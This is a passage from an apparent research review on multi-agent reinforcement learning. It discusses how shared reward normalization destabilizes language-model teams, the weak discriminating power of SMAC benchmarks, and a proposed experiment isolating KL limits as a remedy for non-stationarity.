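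*Dr. MAS* (2026) traces instability in training teams of language models to reward normalization shared across agents. To see how this can happen, suppose one agent's rewards are 0.8 or 1 and another's are 0 or 0.2, each equally often. Normalizing each agent's rewards separately turns its two outcomes into −1 and +1. Normalizing them together turns the first agent's into 0.73 and 1.21, and the second's into −1.21 and −0.73.

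The first agent now reinforces every action it tries, and the second discourages every action it tries. These offsets cancel on average over many samples, but they add noise to each update. The difference between a good and a bad outcome also shrinks from 2 to 0.49. A KL limit would restrain the resulting swings, and a researcher could easily mistake that for a solution to non-stationarity. Normalizing each agent's rewards separately would address the cause of the swings.

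### Easy benchmarks

Many of the tasks are too easy to show differences between methods. In the 2021 results, independent PPO and MAPPO both won more than 96% of games on 17 of the 23 SMAC maps. On some of the other maps, results vary more between runs of the same method than between methods. On 6h_vs_8z, independent PPO's median win rate was 84.4%, with a standard deviation of 33 points across six seeds, so its four-point deficit is weak evidence that MAPPO is better.

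The SMAC maps may also make coordination unusually easy. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that because a battle unfolds over many steps, agents can break a difficult simultaneous decision into a series of easier ones. They found that independent PPO can fail in games that penalize partly coordinated actions. Success on SMAC therefore doesn't show that limiting policy updates solves non-stationarity in games where a teammate's update changes which action is best for an agent.

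### The missing experiment

None of these studies combines simultaneous learners that have separate networks, a KL limit as the only thing varied, and measurements of both the return and how much each agent's environment changes. The table shows which of these conditions each study meets.

| Study | Change in the limit | Separate networks | Measure of policy change or non-stationarity |
|---|---|---|---|
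| Schroeder de Witt and colleagues | Clipping on or off | No | None |
| Sun and colleagues | Several clip ranges | No | Total variation distance between policies |
| Su and Lu | Four KL targets | Yes | None |
| Li and colleagues | Fixed or learned limits, among other changes | Actors only | KL divergence and prediction gap |
| Bhustali and colleagues | None | No | None |

Removing the KL limit from a team of language models with separate parameters sharply reduced accuracy in the 2026 TeamTR experiments described earlier. But those models update one at a time, so the experiments don't show what happens when all agents learn at once. The gains from HATRPO-G, HATRPO-W and the two-learning-rate methods likewise come from changing how agents divide or schedule their updates.

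Researchers could run the missing experiment with an existing algorithm. They could train a team of independent PPO agents with KL limits from 0.0001 to 1, restoring the last acceptable policy whenever an update exceeded the limit. The learning rate, the maximum number of passes and all normalization would stay the same. After each round, they could compute, on a fixed set of states, how much the other agents' new action probabilities had shifted each agent's transition and reward probabilities, and use fresh rollouts to measure how far each critic's estimates lagged behind the true values.

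The most useful addition would be a control in which one agent learns while its teammates' policies stay frozen. If the same KL limit worked best whether or not the teammates were learning, its benefit would probably have little to do with non-stationarity. If the best limit were tighter with learning teammates, and tightened further as more of them learned, that would be direct evidence for the theory's explanation. Training would have to run long enough for teams with the strictest limits to catch up, because otherwise slow learning could be mistaken for poor final performance.
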